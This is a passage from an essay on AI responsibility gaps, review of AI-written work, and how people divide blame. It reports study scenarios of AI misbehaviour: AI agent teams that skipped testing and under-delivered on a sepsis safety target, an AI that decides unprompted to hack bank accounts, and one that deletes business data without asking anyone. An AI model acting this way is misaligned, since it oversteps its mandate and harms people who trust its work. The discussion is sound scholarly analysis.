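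Kiener argues that many people are already answerable for a harm caused by AI. In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, Kiener (2022) also considers whether someone can become answerable by choice. He compares this to consent. A patient can make an operation permissible just by agreeing to it, and perhaps a person can make themselves responsible just by saying so. He rejects a proposal that military commanders should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. But he thinks that, before or after a harm, people can take on an obligation to explain and justify what happened.

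A partner at the consulting firm could tell the department, "I will answer for every AI-assisted report we send you." If a report contained a false citation, the department would then know whom to call, even if the partner had never seen the report and had organised the work well.

The drawback of Kiener's account is that people have to volunteer. The partner with the most to explain may be the least willing to do so, and a junior employee may volunteer under pressure from the partner. Goetze's account is better for the claimant because the duty exists whether or not anyone accepts it. That duty can also include compensation, whereas Kiener's partner has promised only an explanation.

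### Someone who can be hurt by the answer

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) object to both Coeckelbergh and Kiener that an explanation may satisfy nobody if it comes from the wrong person. They also think philosophers have paid too much attention to control and knowledge. Psychological experiments suggest that hunger, tiredness and unnoticed cues can affect people's choices, and that people often invent reasons for what they did. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that some of this research is hard to reproduce. But if it is even partly right, people regularly hold each other responsible for things done without full control or knowledge.

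One argument for holding people responsible is that it makes them more responsible in future. On this view, being responsible is a skill that needs practice, more like being good at mountain biking than like being lactose intolerant. Other people's anger and disappointment help a person improve, but only if that person can feel shame or has something to lose.

Suppose a doctor misses a diagnosis and the patient is permanently disabled. The doctor may not know why they missed it, but both doctor and patient know that the doctor must answer for it. Seeing the patient's distress may lead the doctor to consult a colleague next time. Now suppose an AI system makes the mistake, and a team of medics and engineers only checks samples of its work. None of the team has met the patient or feels obliged to face them. Vallor and Vierkant call this a **vulnerability gap**. To show that the problem is not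 a lack of knowledge, they imagine a medic who invented, built and runs the whole system alone. This medic may not know why it failed either, but clearly must answer to the patient.

A person can also face someone's anger without being able to do anything about its cause. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline help-desk employee who can only point a stranded passenger to an app. The passenger knows it would be unfair to blame the employee, and the employee loses the chance to act responsibly. Whoever answers the claimant in the running case should therefore have the power to change something. The official who approved the cut and the partner who set the deadline could meet some of the people who lost the service, instead of leaving this to a call centre.

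People should also take more care when their work affects those who are more vulnerable. A report on welfare payments needs more checking than one on office furniture, even if the fee is the same. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) distinguishes the inherent vulnerability that everyone has, for example to illness, from the situational vulnerability that circumstances such as poverty create. It calls vulnerability pathogenic when attempts to help create or worsen it. The claimant would be vulnerable in this way if the department offered a chatbot to help people appeal and it gave them the wrong deadline.

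Vallor and Vierkant call their diagnosis precise but their solution incomplete. Meetings with victims would be impractical for a developer with hundreds of millions of users. Some of their evidence is also thin. They say artists who use image generators often seem indifferent to complaints about copying, though they would be ashamed to copy another artist's work themselves. They base this on online conversations, where artists who felt ashamed may have kept quiet. Fines and lost customers can also change a company's behaviour without anyone feeling anything.

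### When everyone is responsible

The obvious objection to sharing responsibility is that each person will leave the task to the others. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, then played a recording of someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% reported the seizure before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

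Groups can also fail when everyone does their part. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) discusses research on the "discursive dilemma", which can arise when a group judges something by several criteria. Suppose three managers hold separate votes on whether a report's sources, figures and legal claims are good enough. One rejects the sources, another the figures and the third the legal claims. Each part passes two to one, so the firm sends out a report that all three consider unfit, even though each voted against the part they thought was wrong.

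Defenders of shared responsibility reply that it requires named roles. First-aid instructors teach people to point at one bystander and tell that person to call an ambulance. If one of the three managers had the final decision, the report would not go out. The others can still have their own tasks, but each task needs one person who knows it is theirs.

British banking law uses this idea. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by hiding behind collective decisions. Since 2016, banks have had to give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If a bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager, but only if they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Without this last requirement, the named manager could become a moral crumple zone.

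Naming a person as responsible also gives everyone else an excuse to ignore problems, as the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed did when a problem lay outside their part of the software. A consultant who notices an odd number in someone else's chapter should still have to report it, and the named person should have to reply.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested named roles in teams of AI agents. In one task, an agent acting as project manager divided the work of writing software among eight others. The software was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to stay within a cost limit that made this impossible, so they had to choose between safety and cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage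 points lower when a team wrote the software than when a single agent did. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software or to try to fix the problems they found.

Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not eliminate the difference. Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the code, worked well with three of the five models tested. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification was the most reliable method. In a second task, building a news recommender, a safety lead alone gave inconsistent results.

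The experiment shows very little about people. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, all the models came from one company, and none of the agents had a career to protect or a boss to fear. Srinivasan and colleagues also took the idea of diffused responsibility from research on humans, so the resemblance is unsurprising. Their results could help a firm organise its teams of AI agents. But an AI agent acting as safety lead has only a task, and a person would still have to answer for how well the agent did it.

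### Who should do what in the running case

The table combines these ideas into one division of tasks. Each role belongs to a named person, and the last column describes what that person owes even if they did their job carefully.

| Role | Task before the report goes out | What they owe if a false citation still causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release lead at the developer | Tell vendors how often the model invents references, and what makes this more likely | An investigation, and a correction if one is feasible |
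| Product lead at the vendor | Have the tool look up references and label those it cannot find | The activity log, and a warning to other customers |
| Partner at the consulting firm | Set a deadline that allows for checking, and let the manager delay the report | An explanation and an apology, and a contribution to the claimant's loss |
| Consultant | Open the cited sources and list any left unchecked | An honest account of what they checked |
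| Manager | Confirm that the checks took place, and refuse to sign if they did not | An account of why they signed |
| Official at the department | Identify the studies on which the decision depends, and have someone verify them | An explanation to the claimant, and a fresh decision |

All the accounts support giving these people real tasks instead of just putting their names on a form. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the responsible person to understand the system, Coeckelbergh wants them to be able to explain its use, and Vallor and Vierkant want them to be able to respond to the person it harmed. None of these philosophers would let the firm treat the AI tool as the answerable party.

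If a manager made every reasonable check but was misled by the vendor, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would trace responsibility back to the vendor. Vallor and Vierkant would still expect the manager to answer to people who had trusted the signature. The table reflects both views, because the manager can owe an account of what happened while the vendor deserves the blame.

It is also unclear who should speak to the claimant. Goetze's account gives the engineers who built the tool a reason to apologise, but an apology from a stranger at a software company would probably puzzle the claimant. The official is a better choice because they made the decision and can reverse it. The others can give the official the facts.

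The hardest conflict is over money. Suppose the firm has £20,000 to spend after the error comes to light. Young's approach favours spending it on better checks, perhaps together with other firms, so that fewer people lose out in future. Goetze's favours compensating the claimant. The claimant should come first, because the firm has other reasons to improve its checks, such as keeping its clients, but few reasons to pay someone who never hired it. None of the accounts shows how to divide the bill between the firm, the vendor and the department.

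The manager's task is the hardest to assign fairly. Assigning it is fair only if a competent person with enough time and authority can tell whether an AI-written report is good enough to sign. If people are bad at this even under good conditions, the partner cannot make the manager responsible for the report by allowing more time.

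## Whether a human reviewer can carry the responsibility

The manager who signs the consultant's report can refuse to send it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call this right to decide formal authority, and distinguish it from real authority, which lies with whoever has the information to make the decision well. A manager with ten minutes to review 200 pages has formal authority but very little real authority. The manager is to blame for the false citation only if they had a realistic chance of finding it and knew to look for such citations.

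### Reviewing the work of an "AI employee"

Some companies give AI systems names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether this changes how managers check the work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its chart. The managers could then take part in an experiment, and the final sample was the 813 who did so and passed an attention check.

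Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Managers in human resources got job descriptions, and those in finance got budget documents. Within each field the documents were the same, but the introduction varied at random. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts, others that the drafts were written by ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and others that the drafts were written by Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

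Afterwards, the managers chose whether to ask for another review. Nearly all of them did when it was free, so the researchers also offered a version of the choice in which managers who asked were rewarded if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised if they had caught more. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

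Across the whole sample, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no statistically significant difference to any of the main results. It did make a difference among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on an org chart. Heil (2026), in a commentary also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, reports the figures from the newest version of the paper. These managers caught 17% fewer errors when they thought an AI employee had written the drafts, and the share asking for another review despite the possible penalty rose from 50% to 72%. They also assigned about 9 fewer points of accountability to themselves and about 8 more to the AI system. The organisation's leaders received only about 5 points in the March draft.

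Published figures for the fall in errors caught differ. The March draft's abstract gives 16%, as does HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which describes a July version. In the March draft, 16% is the fall in a combined score that dropped by about 7 points from 44 and also penalises false alarms. The share of errors caught fell from 37% to about 30%, a 19% reduction. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* gives 18%. The choice of measure explains most of the difference, and small revisions to the analysis could explain the rest. BCG and Fortune also reported the result as if it applied to managers in general, which is more misleading than the differences between the figures.

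The table uses the March draft's rates to show what would happen to 1,000 errors at organisations with AI agents on their charts. The last column assumes that requests for another review are spread evenly over the errors, and that the second reviewer catches 37% of those that reach them.

| Supposed author | Errors the manager misses | Managers who ask for another review | Errors left after the second review |
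|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 630 | 50% | 513 |
| AI employee | 701 | 72% | 514 |
| Human employee | 577 | 36% | 500 |

The manager misses 71 more errors with the "AI employee" label than with the "AI tool" label, but on these assumptions the extra reviews almost exactly offset this. If the label also makes the second reviewer less careful, so that they catch only 30%, about 550 errors remain. Errors that one person has missed are probably harder for the next person to catch too, so the real figures would be worse, by an unknown amount because the experiment ended before any second review. The row for the human employee deserves the least weight, since across the whole sample managers caught the same share of errors for Alex as for the AI tool.

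Wiles told HCAMag that people who start calling their spreadsheet Steve may eventually believe that Steve made the mistake. Klenk's "experience-as-real" could produce the same effect without a name. Wiles also thinks managers who ask for another review are "kicking it down the road", but a manager who has caught few errors is right to ask for help. Under the "AI employee" label, the decision to ask matched the manager's performance more often. That is weak evidence of good judgement because most managers had caught fewer than half of the errors, so asking would have been right anyway.

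### How far to trust the result

A result that appears only in a subgroup could easily be a fluke, because researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will find a difference somewhere. Bedard registered the team's plans for *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026) before the experiment. The public entry lists the outcomes but does not mention organisation charts, and Heil notes that the subgroup comparison was not the team's planned primary comparison.

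The subgroup was also small. If 23% of the final sample worked at organisations with AI agents on their charts, there were only about 60 such managers per label. Judging by how much the scores varied, a study would need about 150 per label for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of 7 points. When a smaller study finds a significant drop, it tends to overestimate the drop, because a modest estimate would not have reached significance.

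The evidence is strongest for the extra requests for review and weakest for the shift in accountability, which was significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

Two features of the study support the result. Wiles and colleagues asked about the charts before the experiment, so the labels could not have influenced the answers. They also checked whether working in the technology industry, working for a large company or using AI daily could explain the result, and none produced the same pattern. The effect is plausible, but someone needs to repeat the experiment with more of these managers. In the meantime, Wiles's advice to give every AI agent a human owner takes little effort and makes sense even if the effect is small.

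### What reviewers miss

A less publicised finding is that, across all organisations, managers who thought an AI tool had written the documents caught only 41% of the planted errors, yet their confidence in signing off the documents averaged about 3.5 out of 5. All of these managers had at least two years of professional experience and reviewed similar documents at least quarterly.

Managers are also poor judges of how carefully they check. In the survey, 66% of managers with AI agents on their organisation's chart said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of other managers. In the experiment, the first group caught no more errors than the second.

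Managers missed just as many errors when they thought a person had written the documents, so the low catch rate has more to do with hurried checking than with AI. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, is a different problem, in which people accept a system's wrong answer when they could have done better using their own judgement.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors diagnostic advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors. The trial shows that doctors trained in using AI still missed some of the errors, though it does not show that they would have done better without AI.

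An earlier experiment is closer to the running case. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem they had designed so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. Today's models would make fewer mistakes on that problem, but the consultants' behaviour may not have changed as much.

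Reviewers can also miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A manager who has opened 200 citations in a row and found them all genuine may not check the next one carefully.

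The employer can add to the problem by approving the tool. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) argues that when employees ask an approved AI system about matters such as pay or leave and get fluent answers, trust in the employer can replace careful checking. An employee who misses a parental leave deadline because the company's own system gave the wrong date has a good excuse. A manager whose job is to review the system's output has a weaker one, unless the firm has told them the system is reliable.

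### When skipping the check makes sense

Reviewers may also skip checks because checking is not worth their time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who decide how much to delegate to AI and how much to verify. In the model, small differences in workers' ability to check can lead to large differences in how much they check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that checking a draft takes 30 minutes, that one draft in ten contains a serious error, and that each error that gets out creates ten hours of extra work for the reviewer. If a reviewer catches 55% of errors, checking prevents an average of 33 minutes of extra work per draft, which is more than the 30 minutes it takes. If a reviewer catches 45%, it prevents 27 minutes, which is less. If both do what saves them time, the first checks every draft and the second checks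 none.

If a better model halves the number of errors, checking saves the better reviewer only 16.5 minutes per draft, so they stop checking too. The number of serious errors that get past this reviewer then rises from 45 to 50 per 1,000 drafts, because the model makes only 50 but the reviewer catches none of them.

The reviewer's calculation also leaves out the claimant's loss. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI that does well on some tasks and badly on similar-looking ones, describes the same conflict inside organisations. Workers save effort by delegating to AI, while the organisation bears the risk of errors, so workers delegate more than the organisation would want. The consulting firm could correct this by counting time spent checking as part of the job and rewarding people for finding errors. If it measures only how many reports each manager approves,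 it shares the blame for the checks managers skip.

### Who does the extra checking

AI can produce a draft much faster than anyone can check it, so reviewers have more to do. Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026) surveyed 44 software practitioners at nine organisations for *The Illusion of Relief*. Of these, 54.5% estimated that AI saved them at least four hours a week, but practitioners also described new work in giving the AI context, correcting its code and verifying the result. One said that the cycle of reviewing, prompting again and evaluating could take more effort than writing the code the traditional way.

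In the same survey, 72.7% thought programmers should be accountable for AI-generated code, and 88.6% wanted humans to control final decisions. Only 52.3% reported that experts reviewed individual outputs. Some of the code may not need that kind of review, but the gap suggests that people accept responsibility more readily than organisations arrange the checking it requires. The survey is small and relies on self-reports, and Dasanayake and colleagues could not tell whether total mental workload had risen or fallen.

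Some of the checking falls on people who never agreed to do it. This happens with "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to work out whether it is any good. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 survey respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the recipient, who had to verify claims, cut unnecessary text or redo the work. One respondent objected to colleagues who send AI-generated text and ask the recipient to verify it, because "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!"

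This complaint doesn't count against the honest note that the junior consultant could have attached to the report. A manager who reads "I have checked twenty of the 150 sources" knows exactly what remains to be done and how long it might take. "AI-generated, please verify" leaves the manager to start from nothing, and it can be a way to avoid blame without doing any work.

Confluence (2026), a newsletter about AI and leadership, describes a survey of 6,000 workers by Glean, which sells AI software to companies. The workers spent an average of 6.4 hours a week making AI output usable, more than they spent producing work with it. Of those who used AI, 69% admitted passing on work they could not stand behind. Such work ranges from work they could not explain to output they believed was wrong, so the share who knowingly passed on errors may be much smaller. Even so, a manager cannot safely assume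 that the consultant has checked the draft.

### The case for human review

Defenders of review can reply that these studies mostly show what happens when people check too much in too little time. The managers in the experiment had four minutes per document if they wanted to finish all five. Wiles and colleagues gave everyone the same amount of time, so their results cannot show how many errors managers with more time would catch.

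Whether a reviewer can catch an error also depends on the type of error. A reviewer who looks up every citation should find nearly all the invented ones, however tired or trusting the reviewer is, but could easily miss an important study that the report leaves out. Heil adds that even a source that exists and supports the claim may be out of date. So a manager can fairly take responsibility for some kinds of error in a report but not others.

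Experience helps reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes, but even very experienced reviewers miss many of them. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time and the very experienced ones 45%.

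Review can work well when an organisation designs the whole process around it. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women this way, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every image without AI, and did 44% fewer readings. The system was not generative, and the radiologists were specialists looking for one disease. A consulting firm could still focus review on the work most likely to be wrong, for example by sending the manager only the citations that a look-up could not find.

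PwC UK's *Human oversight* reports that human checks often fall on routine, low-risk decisions, while decisions that need judgement get limited or inconsistent scrutiny. PwC sells advice on this subject, but the pattern is believable because routine decisions are easier to check. Leaving some work unchecked can be sensible, though. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) points out that people who delegate to AI may be giving it the tasks it does well.

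Making reviewers responsible may improve their reviews. Lindebaum and colleagues argue that managers under time pressure can lose the ability to judge problems for themselves if they use AI as a shortcut, but that managers who know they will have to justify a decision may think harder about whatever the AI has not explained. Their argument, which the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) summarises, is theoretical. If they are right, the consulting firm should tell the manager that the department may ask them to explain the review, and should do so before the review starts, while it can still improve the checking.

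### When a signature is fair

A manager can delegate the work on a report without giving up accountability for it, as *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* argues about AI agents. The same applies to the partner who delegates the review to the manager. Five conditions have to hold before the partner can fairly treat the manager's signature as accepting blame for whatever the review misses:

1. **The manager knows what the signature covers.** They know which parts AI wrote, what the consultant has checked, and whether they are vouching for the sources, the figures or the whole argument.
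2. **The manager can recognise the errors.** A finance manager may be able to check a budget but not a summary of welfare law. A person who cannot read a translated letter cannot review the translation.
3. **The manager has enough time.** The firm should work this out from the number of claims and how long each takes to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the same issue for AI agents, asking how many a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.
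4. **The manager can say no.** They can delay the report or send it back without harming their career, and someone senior has to respond.
5. **The manager finds out what they missed.** *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) counts feedback on quality, along with skill and a degree of autonomy, among the things delegation requires. A reviewer who never hears about mistakes has no way of knowing that they catch only four in ten.

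If all five conditions hold and the manager signs without looking, the manager is to blame, perhaps alongside the consultant. If they hold and the manager checks carefully but misses something subtle, the manager owes the department an explanation but deserves little or no blame.

If the firm did not meet the conditions, most of the blame belongs to whoever could have met them, usually the partner. Putting it on the manager would make them the moral crumple zone for a process that the partner designed. The manager may still be at fault for staying silent. A manager who knows that ten minutes is not enough and signs anyway misleads the department about how much checking the report has had. They could instead write, like the consultant with the honest note, that they have confirmed the sources but not the calculations.

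The fifth condition is the easiest to neglect, because nobody notices a missed error until it causes trouble. Airports address this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff check. A consulting firm could plant a few false citations in drafts, count how many the managers catch, and remove the rest before the reports go out. Managers should know about the practice, and the firm should use the results to decide how much time to allow for checking. If it used the results mainly to discipline managers, they would learn to look for planted errors and might neglect real ones.

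### A study that could settle the dispute

Nobody has yet shown how well ordinary professionals can review AI-written work when they have everything they need. In *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, Rønning (2026) registered an experiment on how people revise an answer after seeing an AI recommendation. The experiment will help measure over-reliance, but the manager in the running case starts with a finished report instead of their own answer, which may make it harder to imagine what a better report would contain.

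A more useful study would take place inside consulting firms, law firms and government departments. Reviewers would receive AI-written reports containing both obvious errors, such as invented sources, and subtle ones, such as a missing study that contradicts the conclusion. The researchers would randomly vary whether reviewers had their usual time or several times as much, whether they knew the subject well, and whether they could delay a report without asking permission. They would need to follow each report through any later reviews and count the serious errors left in the final version, because catching more errors at the first review may achieve little if the next reviewer is then less careful. To test the "AI employee" effect properly, they would also need to vary the label and recruit enough people from organisations that list AI on their organisation charts.

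If reviewers with time, knowledge and authority caught nearly all the serious errors, firms could fairly ask them to take responsibility, as long as the firms provided all three. If they caught only the invented sources, signing a report should make them responsible for its sources and little else. If they still missed half of all errors, it would be unfair to blame the manager, even if the firm allowed more time for review. The firm would have to prevent errors before review or stop using AI for reports on which people's incomes depend, and the department could use the manager's signature only to identify whom to ask first.

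## Whom people blame when generative AI is involved

If the department uses the signature to find someone to ask, the manager may also be blamed, deservedly or not. Several research teams have measured how people divide blame after an AI system contributes to a harm. Most use vignettes, short invented stories that differ in one or two details between groups of participants. If the groups give different answers, those details probably explain why.

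The experiment about Robin's careless blog post worked this way, but Earp and colleagues asked people only about Robin. Newer experiments also let people blame the AI, and their results at first seem to contradict each other.

### An AI partner or a human one

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies that used stories about a two-member team processing loan applications. One member was always human, and the other was an AI system in half of the stories and a human colleague in the rest. Something went wrong, and an internal investigation found the team responsible without establishing who had done what. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher score assigned more to the member who was always human.

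| Study (participants) | Whose responsibility | What went wrong | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302) | The participant's own | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 (602) | An employee's | Falsified financial information | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 (same study) | An employee's | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
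| 3 (296) | The participant's own | Loans that clients could not repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 (601) | The participant's own | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |
| 4 (same study) | That of an employee called Jo | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |

In every version, people assigned the human 7 to 13 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI. The paper's overview gives the largest difference as 14 points, but its statistical tests fit 13. The human's share rose about as much for a filing error as for falsified information.

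Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold a human more responsible when their partner is an AI system because they see the AI as having little freedom to decide what it does. In the second study, they asked participants to divide autonomy between the team members. The human scored about 71 out of 100 with an AI partner and 53 with a human one. This difference in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points that an AI partner added to the human's responsibility. But participants rated autonomy after responsibility, so some may have decided that the human was to blame and then rated the human as more autonomous to justify it.

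Two other explanations had less support. Working with an AI partner did not make participants feel their self-worth was threatened. They rated the AI as having less of a mind than a colleague, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility.

Nyilasy and colleagues also conclude that the effect is strong enough to overcome people's tendency to protect themselves from blame, but their fourth study suggests that the effect and this tendency are about equally strong. Participants gave themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility than they gave Jo in the same position. As a result, people who imagined working with an AI gave themselves about as much responsibility as others gave Jo when Jo worked with a human.

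The slider in the loan studies did not let participants assign responsibility to the bank's managers or the AI's vendor, so the results show how people divide responsibility within a team, but not how much they think the team should bear. When the TRADESAFE survey let workers choose among several parties, few blamed the employee who had handled an unreviewed AI draft. The averages in the loan studies also hide a lot of disagreement. With a human partner, most participants put the slider near the middle, but with an AI partner their answers were much more spread out.

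### Who chose the harmful means

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story in which Henry Brown asks a general-purpose AI system to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack into hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame both fully or neither at all. On average, they gave the AI 74 and Brown 50. In another version, where Brown told the AI to get the money by breaking into the accounts, the averages were 47 for the AI and 87 for Brown.

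This fits the control and knowledge conditions quite well, since Brown had more control over the crime when he ordered it and knew exactly what he was asking for. The conditions fit less well with a third version, in which Brown only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI decides both to seek money and to steal it. He still received 49. It is hard to see why talking about his plans should earn him as much blame as asking for quick money and leaving the method open.

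Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table shows the average blame for a human and an AI in each role.

| Role | Human in this role | AI in this role |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks the bank because the other ordered it | 87 | 47 |
| Asks the other only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Decides to hack the bank after a request for money | 94 | 74 |

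People blamed humans more than AIs in every role. An AI that chose to rob a bank received a lot of blame, but a human who made the same choice received 20 points more.

### Why the results do not conflict

Carro and Lagnado's main result compares an AI with its user in the same story. Nyilasy and colleagues compare a human who works with an AI to a human who works with another human. A person can be blamed more in one comparison and less in the other.

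The first loan study shows this. Participants with an AI partner gave themselves 48 points and the other 52 to the AI, so they held the AI slightly more responsible than themselves. But 48 is still 7 points more than participants gave themselves when their partner was human.

Participants also had different information. In the loan studies, nobody knew who had made the mistake, and participants seem to have assumed that the human was in charge. The bank story specified who had chosen the crime. When Carro and Lagnado put a human and an AI in the same role, their results matched those of the loan studies.

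In the running case, the consultant asked for a report and the tool invented the citation unprompted, much as the AI in the story chose to hack the bank. People might therefore blame the tool more than the consultant, but still blame the consultant more than they would if a junior colleague had made up the source. However, the consultant could read the draft before passing it on, whereas Brown never approved the hacking. In that respect, the consultant is more like the careless blogger in Earp and colleagues' experiment.

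### What happens when the story has more parts

Carro and Lagnado also tested scenarios in which a developer was at fault too. In one, the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Brown asked only for money, but he left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. His blame rating fell from 50 to 36 despite this extra carelessness. The developer received 82, and the AI's rating did not change significantly. When Brown had ordered the hacking himself, adding a developer that knew of the danger and released the system anyway did not reduce his blame.

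The fall from 50 to 36 is weak evidence because it was only just statistically significant and compares participants from two separate studies who read slightly different stories. The developer was also careless in both versions, so the experiment does not show that merely mentioning a developer helps the user.

Splitting the AI into parts had a larger effect. Another group read that a language model had planned the hacking and a separate tool had carried it out. Brown again asked only for money, but his blame fell from 50 to 28, while the model received 70 and the tool 79. Carro and Lagnado had suggested that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans, but here Brown's blame fell even though no human was added.

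The problem of many hands usually concerns people, but a list of software components may also make it harder for readers to see who is responsible. If the vendor in the running case explained the false citation to the department by describing a search module, a drafting model and a formatting tool, the department might blame the consultant less. It might also overlook whoever at the vendor had left out a step to look up references.

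### Mock jurors who blamed the AI

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with the AI's share of the blame once they learn that the AI cannot bear any. They asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors, working alone online. Each person judged two of four invented lawsuits over a $100,000 loss.

One of the lawsuits is close to ordinary office work. An author emails his unpublished novel to friends as a normal PDF, although his publisher had advised him to consider view-only links. Instead of reading it, one friend, an editor, uploads it to an AI system and asks for feedback. The company trains the system on users' files unless they opt out. Strangers later get the system to reproduce long excerpts of the novel, and the author loses a book deal.

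The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. The deployer in these stories had also developed the system, so this category would include both the vendor and the developer in the running case. The jurors then learned that an AI system is not a legal person, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how their percentages would affect compensation, and could revise those percentages.

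Of the 190 jurors who passed an attention check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did so most often in the story about the author and in one about an AI that deletes a neighbour's business data while fixing a website. One juror gave the AI 65% because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". Another blamed the AI for repeating confidential text but added that it was "up to the deployer to teach it that".

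Nguyen and colleagues asked all the jurors how much self-control, planning and feeling they saw in the AI systems they used every day. Their answers were at most weakly related to how much fault they assigned to the AI, so the jurors who blamed it were not simply those who thought of AI as a kind of person.

### Blame leakage

When jurors can no longer blame the AI, they shift its share of the blame to others. Nguyen and colleagues call the part that falls on the victim or the user "blame leakage", and they measure it in two ways.

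**Absolute leakage** takes as its standard a deployer that absorbs the AI's whole share. Any net increase for the other two parties is then leakage:

absolute leakage = change in the victim's share + change in the user's share

**Proportional leakage** allows every remaining share to grow at the same rate until the total is 100 again:

expected share = 100 × first share ÷ (100 − the AI's share)

proportional leakage = (victim's new share − expected share) + (user's new share − expected share)

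Three jurors in the story about the author began by assigning 10% of the blame to the author (the victim), 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor (the user) and 15% to the AI. One of them, P033, then changed the shares to 25% for the author, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the editor, leaving none for the AI. The author's share rose by 15 points and the editor's by 10, so the absolute leakage is 25 points. If the AI's 15% had been divided in proportion to the other parties' original shares, the author would have had 11.8% and the editor 41.2%. Their actual shares were 13.2 and 3.8 points higher, so the proportional leakage is about 17 points. The deployer's share fell, although it had trained the AI on the author's novel.

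Most US states follow some version of comparative negligence, which reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. The table shows what the author would receive for his $100,000 loss. The last column assumes each defendant pays only its own share.

| Juror | New shares: victim, deployer, user | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage | Author receives if both defendants pay | Author receives if the editor has no money |
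|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10%, 55%, 35% | 0 | −8 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| P099 | 12%, 47%, 41% | 8 | 0 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| P033 | 25%, 30%, 45% | 25 | 17 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Compared with P167's revision, P033's costs the author $15,000 if everyone pays and $25,000 if the editor has no money. Yet P033 had learned nothing new about what the author did. A few states still follow an older rule under which a victim with any fault gets nothing. In those states, a juror who raises a victim's share of fault from 0% to 1% takes away the whole $100,000.

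Jurors gave the AI some fault in 97 of the 389 usable records, each of which contains one juror's answers about one case. Absolute leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 (73%). It went only to the victim in 23 records, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. Proportional leakage occurred in 26 of 95 records (27%), which exclude two of the 97 because the AI had received all the fault in them. Small changes did not count as leakage by either measure.

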